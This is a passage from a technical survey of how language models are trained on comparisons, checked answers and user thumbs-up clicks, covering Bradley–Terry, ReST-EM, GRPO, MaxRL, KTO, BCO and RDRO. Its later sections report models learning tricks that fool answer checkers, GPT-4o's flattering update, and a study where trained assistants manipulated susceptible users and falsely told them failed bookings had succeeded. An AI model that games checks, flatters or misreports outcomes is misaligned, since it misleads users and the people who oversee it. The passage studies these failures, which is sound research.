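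Three outcomes are enough to see why. Suppose a cube stops on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. When the judge compares "middle" with "left", "middle" wins whenever the cube stopped on the right, because it is closer. That happens half the time, and "middle" beats "right" equally often for the same reason. "Left" and "right" also split evenly, so Bradley–Terry gives each outcome a probability of one third. More comparisons would only bring the estimate closer to one third.

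If we know the judge's rule, we can recover the true probabilities from the same comparisons. "Middle" beats "left" exactly when the cube stops in the middle or on the right, so the probabilities of middle and right must add up to 0.5. The probabilities of middle and left must also add up to 0.5, by the same reasoning. Since all three add up to 1, the probability of the middle must be zero. Shi and colleagues trained a second model with a likelihood based on this kind of rule, and it assigned a probability of at most 0.6% to events that never occurred.

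Replacing the logistic curve with the normal curve would not help, because any symmetric curve gives equal scores when all three comparisons split evenly. The mistake is to treat how often an outcome wins comparisons as how often it happens.

The robot was supposed to reject a push if the forecast risk was above a threshold, and the distortion increased the safe pushes it wrongly rejected from 1.7% of all pushes to about 13%. Choosing a new threshold recovered most of the lost performance, but that required the true frequencies, which the comparisons were meant to replace. Shi and colleagues tested only one small model, one task and one judge, and did not vary β or the reference policy. However, they calculated the objective's optimum before training, without reference to the forecaster, and it assigned a probability of 37.9% to events that never occurred, close to the observed results.

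A response that wins comparisons may deserve a high probability even if it was uncommon before, because a chatbot's response probabilities are not forecasts. The result matters more for the inference framework, where a likelihood is supposed to describe how the evidence arose. Shi and colleagues knew their judge's rule more exactly than any developer knows the rule that human raters follow.

### When the ranking is enough

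*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves the best response unchanged. This is true if a program generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, but the reward-tilted distribution also depends on the size of the differences between rewards. Replacing the rewards −2, −1, −0.5 and 0 with −4, −1, −0.25 and 0 preserves their order. But at β = 1, the probability of A falls from 0.212 to 0.032, and C (0.408) overtakes B (0.385) as the most likely response.

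Kallus (2025) works out which errors are harmless under a KL penalty in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*. Rescaling all the rewards is harmless if the developer fixes the amount of divergence instead of β, as in MPO. In the earlier example, where noisier raters halved the fitted rewards, fixing the divergence at its original 0.230 would lower β to 0.5 and raise D from 0.094 back to 0.157.

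A curve of the wrong shape causes more serious errors. Suppose raters follow Bradley–Terry 90% of the time and pick at random otherwise. If we fit the logistic curve to direct comparisons, a true reward difference of 0.5 is estimated as 0.45, but a difference of 6 is estimated as 2.90. The order is still correct, but if we reduce β to correct the small difference, a response 6 points below the best becomes about 16 times as likely, relative to the best response, as it should be.

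Kallus's remedy is to fit the curve and the policy together, assuming only that the curve never decreases. This can recover the right policy if the comparisons cover three or more responses to a prompt and a wide enough range of differences. Like Pitis's derivation of the exponential, the proof uses the way differences add up across three responses.

The size of reward differences also matters when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, and a risky action is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risky action is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who compares outcomes without error prefers the win to 0 and 0 to the loss in both cases, so the ranking does not reveal the best action. If a rater makes more mistakes when rewards are closer, those mistakes reveal the size of the win, but we can calculate it only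 if we know how mistakes depend on reward differences.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, about watching someone who is still learning which actions are best. If we assume only that the person's average loss compared with the best action shrinks towards zero, we can learn which action is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover the reward differences. If we instead assume that the person chooses with exponential probabilities based on steadily improving estimates, we can recover the differences by counting their actions.

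When raters disagree, even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose 60% of people value response X 3 points more than Y, and the other 40% value Y 10 points more. If each person follows Bradley–Terry, X wins 57% of comparisons, although Y is better by 2.2 points on average. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when preferences depend on an unobserved variable and pairs are drawn uniformly, Bradley–Terry ranks options by their average chance of winning instead of their average value. Kallus's method would not correct this, because any increasing curve fitted to these choices puts X ahead.

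## Checked answers as observed success events

Fitting rewards to people's choices is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. The program can compare the solution to a maths problem with a known answer, or run code against a set of tests, and its verdict can serve as the optimality variable. If the same response always gets the same verdict, p(O=1 | x, y) is either 0 or 1, and nobody has to justify an exponential form or a model of how raters choose.

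### Filtering as exact conditioning

If a checker accepts C and D and rejects A and B, the posterior gives C 0.75 and D 0.25, as under the pass-or-fail rule. The normalising constant is now the model's success rate, 0.2, which we can estimate by counting accepted samples. We can sample from the posterior exactly by drawing responses from the reference policy until the checker accepts one, which takes five draws on average in this example.

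The KL-penalised objective with a reward of 1 or 0 gives a softer version of the same thing. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes that the exponential tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. At β = 1 that factor is 2.02 in the example, so C rises to 0.303 and D to 0.101. β affects only how often the policy is right, so *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* suggests choosing the success rate and working out β from it. A target of 90% requires β = 0.28 in the example, but 0.45 for a model that starts at 50%. Any rule that gives success more weight than failure leads to the same family of policies, so the rule doesn't have to be exponential.

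*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that conditioning on success maximises improvement within a limit on chi-squared divergence, and that the data determine this limit automatically. The relative improvement equals the size of the policy change, measured by the same divergence. In the example, the success rate rises from 0.2 to 1, a relative gain of 4. The chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy, is also 4.

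Russo's result covers tasks where outcomes depend on chance, the case that caused problems for exponentiated rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, an action's average reward is its success rate, so conditioning on success does not favour an action for being risky. If a tool call succeeds 50% of the time and answering from memory succeeds 40% of the time, one update raises the probability of calling the tool from 50% to 56%. Exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, and *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that repeating it leads to an optimal policy in a broad class of problems.

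### ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied this idea to language models and explicitly defined the optimality variable. They allow p(O=1 | x, y) to be proportional to any non-negative, non-decreasing function of the reward, and in their experiments they use the checker's verdict. Their method, ReST-EM, samples solutions from the current model and discards the incorrect ones (the E-step), then refits the original pretrained model to the rest (the M-step). The refitted model generates the next batch.

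"Beyond Human Data" tested ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition maths problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. Test accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points on both datasets. On MATH, the largest model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. On APPS, a second round made the test results worse, probably because the model overfitted the smaller set of problems. Training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, even when both training sets had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so problems.

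With exact updates, a second round would change nothing, because the checker accepts every response left after the first. An exponential likelihood would instead sharpen the policy every round. In practice, further rounds help because the samples are limited and the network generalises, so an improved model can solve problems on which the earlier one found no correct answer.

Training on checked answers has become the dominant way to teach language models to reason. The usual method is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which updates the model after each small batch of fresh samples, often with GRPO. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that several algorithms of this kind maximise the average, over prompts, of an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, and that the function differs between algorithms.

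### Average success and average log success

Let p(x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x correctly. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average of p(x) over prompts. Expectation-maximisation, applied to each prompt separately, maximises the average of log p(x). The gradient of log p(x) is the gradient of p(x) multiplied by 1/p(x). This factor is about 1.1 for a prompt the model solves 90% of the time and 10 for one it solves 10% of the time.

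The two objectives can rank models differently. Suppose one model solves two prompts with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another solves each with probability 0.45. The first model has the higher average success probability (0.5 against 0.45), but the second has the higher average log probability of success (−0.80 against −1.20).

Both objectives are likelihoods, but of different events. Average success is the probability of answering a randomly drawn prompt correctly. Average log success corresponds to the probability of answering every prompt correctly with one attempt at each, which is 0.09 for the first model and 0.20 for the second. To choose between the objectives by maximum likelihood, we first have to say which event we are assuming.

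Training still assumes success on each prompt, even though the checker's verdicts are real, and uses those verdicts to find out which responses are consistent with success. On a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, the checker reports about nine failures for every success. Without this assumption, a policy fitted to the verdicts would still succeed 10% of the time.

ReST-EM falls between the two objectives. Singh and colleagues derive it from the logarithm, but their training formula omits the division by each problem's success rate. With their 32 samples per maths problem, a problem solved 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions, and one solved 10% of the time yields about 3. To limit this imbalance, they kept at most ten solutions per problem, which reduces the ratio from nine to one to about three to one. Exact expectation-maximisation would give both problems the same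 total weight.

GRPO divides each prompt's update by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) when rewards are 0 or 1. With large groups, this maximises a third function, 2 arcsin(√p), according to Davis and Recht. The table gives the weight that each objective places on the gradient of p(x). The last column is for maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL), which approximates the logarithm from a limited number of samples.

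| Success rate | Average success | GRPO | Average log success | MaxRL, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 | 14.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives equal weight to prompts that the model almost always solves and prompts that it almost never solves. Some versions drop the division by the standard deviation, which makes average success the objective again.

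### Training on the logarithm

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) introduced MaxRL, which relies on the fact that the gradient of log p(x) is the average gradient of log π(y | x) over correct responses. Ordinary policy-gradient training divides the sum of the gradients for the correct responses by the number of samples, whereas MaxRL divides it by the number of correct responses.

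If no sample is correct, MaxRL skips the prompt. With 16 samples, this happens 85% of the time on a prompt with a 1% success rate, so the weight in the table is 14 instead of 100. More samples bring the weight closer to that of the logarithm, whereas in ordinary policy-gradient training they only make the estimate less noisy.

A series expansion relates log p to repeated attempts. If pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, the gradient of log p is the sum over all k of the gradient of pass@k divided by k. The gradient of average success is only the first term of this sum, so it leaves out the value of occasionally finding an answer that the model usually misses.

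Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could calculate the exact likelihood. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched ordinary maximum likelihood training, while the standard policy gradient barely improved from a low starting accuracy. They then trained a small network to solve mazes and compared MaxRL with RLOO, which maximises average success. MaxRL did better with 4 samples per maze than RLOO did with 128.

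They also trained two language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems, using 16 samples per prompt and 1,000 training steps. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's first-attempt accuracy matched or beat GRPO's. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, MaxRL also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the original model. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same pass@k. This saving is useful only if a reliable checker can pick out the correct answer.

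Davis and Recht had seen no reason to prefer any of these functions to average success. With a single prompt, all the functions have the same optimum, and a sufficiently flexible model could reach 100% on every prompt under any of them. Davis and Recht also doubted that the logarithm is a natural maximum likelihood objective when a prompt has several correct answers. Tajwar and colleagues avoid this objection in mathematics by treating the final answer as the data and the reasoning as hidden. For programs, where many texts can be correct, the data has to be the event that the program passes the tests.

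The argument about optima is compatible with the experimental results, since Davis and Recht accept that the function can affect the course of training. A real run stops early and uses a limited model, so it matters which prompts get the most weight. The results favour the logarithm in the settings that Tajwar and colleagues tried, but a developer who cares only about first-attempt accuracy across typical prompts could still reasonably choose average success.

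Some tasks have graded rewards, such as the speed of a program. If every response above one threshold counts as a success, training does not reward improving a response that already passes. Russo also warns that thresholds can lead training away from the true goal. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the log-probability of exceeding a threshold over all possible thresholds. On a code optimisation task, the best of 1,024 samples from the model trained this way achieved a 7.7-fold speedup, whereas models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input program.

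### Keeping all the correct answers

Even when prompts are weighted well, a model may not keep several correct answers to the same prompt. The filtered distribution would keep them, but a language model may be unable to represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows this with three-token sequences that are valid if the first and last tokens match. The policy conditioned only on the previous token, so it could not enforce the rule in general. After KL-penalised training at β = 0.1, it gave 97% of its probability to one of the nine valid sequences.

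We also can't fix this by minimising KL(π ‖ filtered distribution), because that divergence is infinite for any policy that ever makes a mistake. The M-step uses the opposite direction, KL(filtered distribution ‖ π), which is finite. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) use a family of divergences that ranges between the two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof.

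GRPO greatly improved first-attempt success on 200 held-out problems, but the original model overtook it once each had 16 attempts. A setting close to KL(filtered distribution ‖ π) solved the most problems within 256 attempts and still beat the original model on the first attempt. Settings close to the other end of the range matched the first-attempt success of reinforcement learning. The version of GRPO tested did not divide by the standard deviation, so the unusual weighting of prompts which that division causes cannot explain the loss of diversity. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of task.

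### What the checker observed

A checker that looks only at the final answer can accept faulty reasoning. Suppose C reaches the right answer by mistake and D reaches it through correct reasoning. Filtering raises C's probability from 0.15 to 0.75, still three times D's. This is the correct posterior given that the final answer matches, but conditioning on every step being sound would give D all the probability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) assumes that the checker accepts every response whose steps are all correct, but may accept others too.

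Singh and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried showing the model the correct answer and asking for a solution that led to it. This substantially increased the number of solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning, so they did not use the technique.

Lucky answers make up a larger share of successes on hard prompts. Suppose a question has four options, and a model reasons soundly 1% of the time and guesses otherwise. The checker accepts about 26% of its responses, and 96% of those are guesses. On a second four-option question, where the model reasons soundly 60% of the time, only 14% of the accepted responses are guesses. The logarithm gives the first question 2.7 times as much weight as the second. Still, a sound solution is four times as likely to pass as a guess, so filtering raises the odds of sound reasoning fourfold. If this improvement carries over to new questions,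 repeated training should gradually replace guessing with sound reasoning.

The same process can also teach the model to fool the checker. Suppose a trick always passes, an honest attempt passes 20% of the time, and the model initially uses the trick in one of every thousand responses. Each round of conditioning multiplies the odds of the trick by five. If the trick works on new prompts and honest attempts do not improve, the model will use it about three quarters of the time after five rounds.

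A more detailed reward can add new ways to cheat. *Physics-R1* (2026), which provides problems and checkers for training models in physics, compares a simple right-or-wrong reward with a five-component reward. Some of the extra credit depends on formatting that a model can get right without solving the problem, and the paper recommends the simple reward.

In all these cases, the observed event is that the checker accepted the response. How strongly this supports correctness depends on the ways an incorrect response could also have passed. Lean rules out many of them by checking every step of a proof, but it cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

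## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down as observed success events

A program can check a sum, but it can't check whether advice about a difficult conversation was any good. For that, developers can use the verdicts of their users. Many chatbots let people click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a response, which gives unpaired feedback: a label of "good" or "bad" on a single response, with nothing to compare it to. Each click looks like an observation of the optimality variable, with O = 1 for a thumbs-up and O = 0 for a thumbs-down. This reading relies on four premises:

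1. The click depends only on the prompt and the response.
2. All users have the same threshold for a good response.
3. Silence says nothing about quality.
4. Approval is the success that the developer wants.

### Who clicks, and when

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on the heart emojis that users attach to its messages. They first trained a classifier to predict whether a response would get a heart, given up to ten turns of conversation. Users often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Treating the earlier conversation as part of the prompt accounts for some of this pattern. But a response that says goodbye can also prompt the user to end the conversation and leave a heart.

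Users also differ in how easily they approve. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) models this by giving each item a shared score between 0 and 1 and each user a personal threshold. A user rates an item positively only if its score is above their threshold. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of users who approve of an item equals its score. If all users had the same threshold, their ratings could only sort items into two groups. *Two is better than one* (2026) accordingly recommends asking different users questions of different strictness, and proves that using even two versions of a question gives more accurate results than using one.

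Different thresholds therefore help, as long as strict and lenient users rate the same kinds of response. If strict users mostly ask for code and lenient users mostly ask for poems, a model trained on everyone's clicks will underrate code. *PEBS* (2026) describes a similar problem with scores from 0 to 100, where a reward model trained on the pooled data fits an average rater who matches no actual person.

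### What silence hides

Most responses get no click. In Meta's data, only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system in which only 34% of the feedback was positive, although an estimated 83% of responses were satisfactory. If both figures are right, dissatisfied users were more than nine times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The 83% comes from an earlier publication on the same correction method, so it isn't independent evidence that the method works.

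Clicks alone can't show whether satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates. Suppose 1,000 responses receive 20 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. We would expect these counts if half the responses were good and 4% of users clicked whether satisfied or not, but also if 80% were good and 2.5% of satisfied users clicked, compared with 10% of dissatisfied ones.

Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add rough outside knowledge of how often each kind of user clicks. They tested this by simulating users who mostly stayed silent, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. The raw average of the clicks missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, and their corrected estimate missed it by 4 to 13. Without the outside knowledge, the error was still 22 to 33 points.

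A developer who only wants to train a model can sometimes ignore this problem. If satisfied users click thumbs-up at the same rate, *a*, for every response, the probability of a thumbs-up is *a* × p(O=1 | x, y), and *a* cancels when we condition on success. We can then treat silence as "no thumbs-up", which is how Han and colleagues labelled messages without hearts. In their data, however, users gave hearts to goodbyes for reasons other than quality, so *a* varied with the response.

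Another option is to discard the cases with no click. If satisfied users click at rate a and dissatisfied users at rate b, the odds of a thumbs-up among the remaining cases are the true odds of satisfaction multiplied by a/b. This shifts the log-odds for every response by the same constant, which is easy to correct for under a logistic likelihood.

### Three likelihoods for a click

Here is the probability of a thumbs-up for each of the four responses under three likelihoods. The logistic likelihood is σ(r − δ), with threshold δ = −1.

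| Response | Reward | Pass if reward is at least −0.5 | exp(r) | σ(r − δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| C | −0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

The pass-or-fail rule suits a program that always gives the same verdict, but it gives a thumbs-up for A zero probability. The exponential has a similar problem with thumbs-down. Because a click has only two outcomes, setting the probability of a thumbs-up to exp(r) makes the probability of a thumbs-down 1 − exp(r), which is zero for D. A single accidental thumbs-down for D would therefore contradict the model. Subtracting a constant from every reward avoids the zero, but the choice axioms do not determine that constant.

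The exponential also makes training unstable when success is nearly certain. For a response with a 99% approval rate, one thumbs-down pushes the reward down 99 times as hard as one thumbs-up pushes it up. Under the logistic likelihood, the gradient of a single click with respect to the reward never exceeds 1 in magnitude, and rewards can take any value.

Each curve implies a different distribution of personal thresholds. The logistic curve requires a bell-shaped distribution centred on δ. The exponential curve requires 63% of users to have thresholds between −1 and 0, and nobody to have a threshold above 0. The bell shape is more plausible for a large population, although it is still an assumption.

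The logistic curve can account for one kind of selective feedback, in which dissatisfied users are more likely to click than satisfied ones. If they are nine times as likely, δ rises by log 9, or about 2.2, and the differences between rewards stay the same. The exponential curve has no parameter to account for this. When approval is as rare as Meta's hearts, the two curves are nearly the same.

### KTO

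The best-known method for unpaired feedback is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gambles. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and are more sensitive to losses than to gains.

KTO applies this to the change in a response's probability during training. For each response it calculates

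u = β ( log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − z₀ ),

where z₀ is the reference point. The value of the response is λ_D σ(u) if users liked it and λ_U σ(−u) if they disliked it, and training maximises the average value. The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default.

In theory z₀ is KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), the average log-ratio over the new model's own responses. Raising the probability of a liked response therefore counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds that average. Sampling new responses to compute z₀ would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

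KTO uses a logistic curve where control as inference would use an exponential, but it doesn't fit that curve as a likelihood, because it maximises σ(u) instead of log σ(u). Suppose a fraction p of users like a response and both weights are 1. Its average value is

p σ(u) + (1 − p) σ(−u) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) σ(u).

If p is above one half, training pushes u as high as it can, whether 51% or 95% of users approve, so the ideal result is more like a majority vote than a graded approval rate.

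Fitting a likelihood worked less well in practice. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced σ with log σ, accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. They suggest that KTO benefits from ignoring examples that look badly wrong. For a liked response with u = −4, the gradient with respect to u has size 0.98 in the log version and 0.02 in KTO. The smaller gradient helps if the label was a misclick, but it may also stop the model from learning from the correct examples that would improve it most.

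Real feedback rarely has equal numbers of good and bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that make λ_D n_D between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U n_U, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of liked and disliked responses. With ten dislikes for every like and λ_U = 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15. These weights also lower the share of likes a response needs for training to favour it, from more than half to 7% when λ_D = 13.3.

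Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO's weighting of liked and disliked responses by discarding 90% of the liked responses from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and KTO still outperformed DPO. In a separate comparison on UltraFeedback, KTO scored 53.5% on maths problems and DPO scored 40.0%. KTO still reached 50.0% when trained on only one response from each pair, which halved its data. However, these labels came from splitting comparisons into individual responses, so the results don't show how KTO handles real clicks. The researchers also say that a value function based on money gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

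### Binary classifier optimisation

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as ordinary classification. Its method, BCO, uses the same implicit reward as DPO, r_θ = β log(π_θ/π_ref), and predicts a thumbs-up with probability σ(r_θ − δ). The loss is −log σ(r_θ − δ) for a liked response and −log σ(δ − r_θ) for a disliked one. Unlike KTO's loss, this is a true negative log-likelihood of the feedback.

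BCO's loss is provably always higher than DPO's loss on the same pair of responses. In the earlier example of a rater who tests C and B independently, the chance that C passes and B fails is 0.38. BCO scores a model on a probability of this kind, while DPO divides that probability by the chance that exactly one response passes, which gives 0.73. Because the divisor is below 1, BCO's probability is always lower and its loss is always higher. Reducing BCO's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss, although the two losses need not have the same minimum.

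The shift δ must account for both the users' threshold and β log Z(x), which does not cancel when there is only one response. For the four responses at β = 1, a threshold of −1 becomes δ = 0.14. Both Z(x) and the threshold can differ between prompts, but BCO uses one δ for all of them. Jung and colleagues set δ halfway between the average implicit rewards of liked and disliked responses, which tightens the upper bound on DPO's loss.

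With the right δ, the ideal BCO policy multiplies each response's reference probability by [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β), where p is the response's approval rate. Conditioning on approval multiplies it by p instead, so the BCO policy differs from the posterior, as the DPO policy does under independent testing. Under the logistic likelihood in the table, with β = 1, BCO multiplies the odds of C over B by 1.65, compared with 1.24 for conditioning.

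BCO also corrects for differences between the prompts behind likes and dislikes. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its likes come from writing prompts and most of its dislikes from coding prompts. A classifier could then learn to recognise the topic instead of the quality of the response. BCO trains a small model to estimate how likely each prompt is to come from the liked set, and gives dislikes more weight when that probability is higher.

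Jung and colleagues tested both corrections with a 1.6-billion-parameter model. They counted an UltraFeedback score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. With plain classification, the model won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The win rate rose to 13.8% with the shift alone, 14.8% with the prompt weights alone, and 16.2% with both.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* that δ can still drift towards whichever group is larger, liked or disliked responses, if it is set to the average of all the rewards in a batch. If liked responses average 1 and disliked ones −1, the midpoint is 0, but a batch with 90% dislikes has an average of −0.8. They instead keep a running average for each group and set δ to the midpoint of the two.

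### Estimating the approved distribution directly

A further group of methods does without a curve linking reward to approval. They compare two distributions: p⁺(y | x), the distribution of approved responses, and p⁻(y | x), the distribution of disapproved ones. If users label responses from the reference policy and approve a fraction α of them, then

π_ref = α p⁺ + (1 − α) p⁻.

The training target is p⁺. By Bayes' rule, p⁺(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) p(O=1 | x, y)/α, so for any form of the likelihood, the target is exactly the posterior given a thumbs-up.

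*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) introduced DDRO, a method of this kind that estimates the ratio p⁻/p⁺. As data grows, the trained policy should converge to p⁺. But the ratio is infinite for any response that nobody approves, and training was unstable. A modified loss made DDRO usable but removed the guarantee of convergence.

*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) estimates p⁺/π_ref instead. This ratio equals a response's approval rate divided by the average approval rate α, so it can't exceed 1/α. With T = log(π_θ/π_ref), the paper's method, RDRO, uses a loss of (1 + α) log(1 + e^T) − T for approved responses and (1 − α) log(1 + e^T) for disapproved ones. The loss stops raising an approved response's probability once the response is 1/α times as likely as under the reference policy.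 The gradient contains a logistic function, but only to estimate the ratio, so RDRO makes no assumption about how users choose.

RDRO assumes that α is the same for every prompt. Suppose a developer sets α to 0.4, but users approve 90% of the responses to an easy prompt. A response that every user approves should become at most 1.11 times as likely (1/0.9), but RDRO would push it towards 2.5 times (1/0.4). Takahashi and colleagues propose estimating α for each prompt but leave this to future work. In their tests, performance was not very sensitive to α.

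These are the win rates, in per cent, for Llama 3 8B against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that corrects for answer length.

| Method | One response per prompt | Liked and disliked response for every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 9.3 | 13.9 |
| DDRO | 15.7 | 17.3 |
| RDRO | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| DPO, trained on pairs | – | 16.0 |

RDRO's advantage was largest with one response per prompt, which is closer to real click data. DPO beat RDRO on two smaller Qwen models, scoring 12.4% to RDRO's 8.8% on the 3-billion-parameter one. The comparison may be unfair to KTO, because Takahashi and colleagues trained every method with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. At the recommended rate, KTO scored 18.9% on the same benchmark with Llama 3 8B, although the training data were different.

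KTO, BCO and RDRO need a label on every response they learn from, but most responses in deployment have none. Positive-unlabelled learning can use the unlabelled responses by treating them as a mixture of good and bad ones. If 40% of them are good, we can calculate the average loss from treating all unlabelled responses as bad, then subtract 0.4 times the average loss from treating approved responses as bad. The remainder comes from the bad responses, provided that approved responses are typical of good ones. Ma and colleagues applied this to personalised writing, with a user's own texts as the approved examples and other people's texts as the unlabelled ones. They report better results than KTO and BCO, but did not test the method on clicks.

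### GPT-4o and the wrong kind of success

Even a perfect model of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks would predict only what users approve of. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

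According to OpenAI's longer account in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. The trial and the clicks both relied on users' approval, so neither could detect sycophancy that users liked. Since the update combined several changes, the effect of the clicks alone cannot be determined from this episode.

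Repeatedly conditioning a model on user approval can turn a small preference for flattery into a large share of flattering answers. Suppose a model flatters half the time, and users approve of 80% of flattering answers and 60% of honest ones. Conditioning once on approval raises the share of flattery to 57%, and ten rounds, each starting from the previous result, raise it to 95%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers.

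Preference training can make a model validate users too often, but so can supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 validated the user 37% of the time as a base model and 81% of the time after supervised fine-tuning.

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of user reactions better than the GPT-4o episode does, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and gave each at least a million prompts from real users.

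| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Across ten earlier models, the classifier's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of heart reactions. But the classifier was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. The version trained with the highest weight on this score became more cheerful and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished talking.

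### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users reward harmful behaviour. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B with KTO on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and susceptible users rated it well when it encouraged those urges. In another, a booking tool failed and the user did not see the error.

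The therapist learned to encourage the harmful behaviour, and the booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the therapist's users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them from details about their character and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Bayes' rule leads to the same behaviour, because a user's traits are part of the prompt and the posterior given approval puts more weight on encouragement for users who approve of it. The false booking confirmations also depend on the difference between what happened and what the user could see, which correcting for thresholds or silence would not remove.

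Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behaviour in two ways. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it could make the manipulation subtler. For example, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of booking. The study used only simulated users, designed to reward bad behaviour, so it shows what training on such feedback can do but doesn't measure how common that feedback is.

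Developers have proposed other repairs but tested them less. Han and colleagues found that giving hearts less weight avoided the repeated goodbyes but lost most of the gain in hearts. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also scores highly on helpfulness, but did not test this. Filtering unsafe examples out of the classifier's data barely reduced its bias against refusals. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and later said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. It did not report results in either account.

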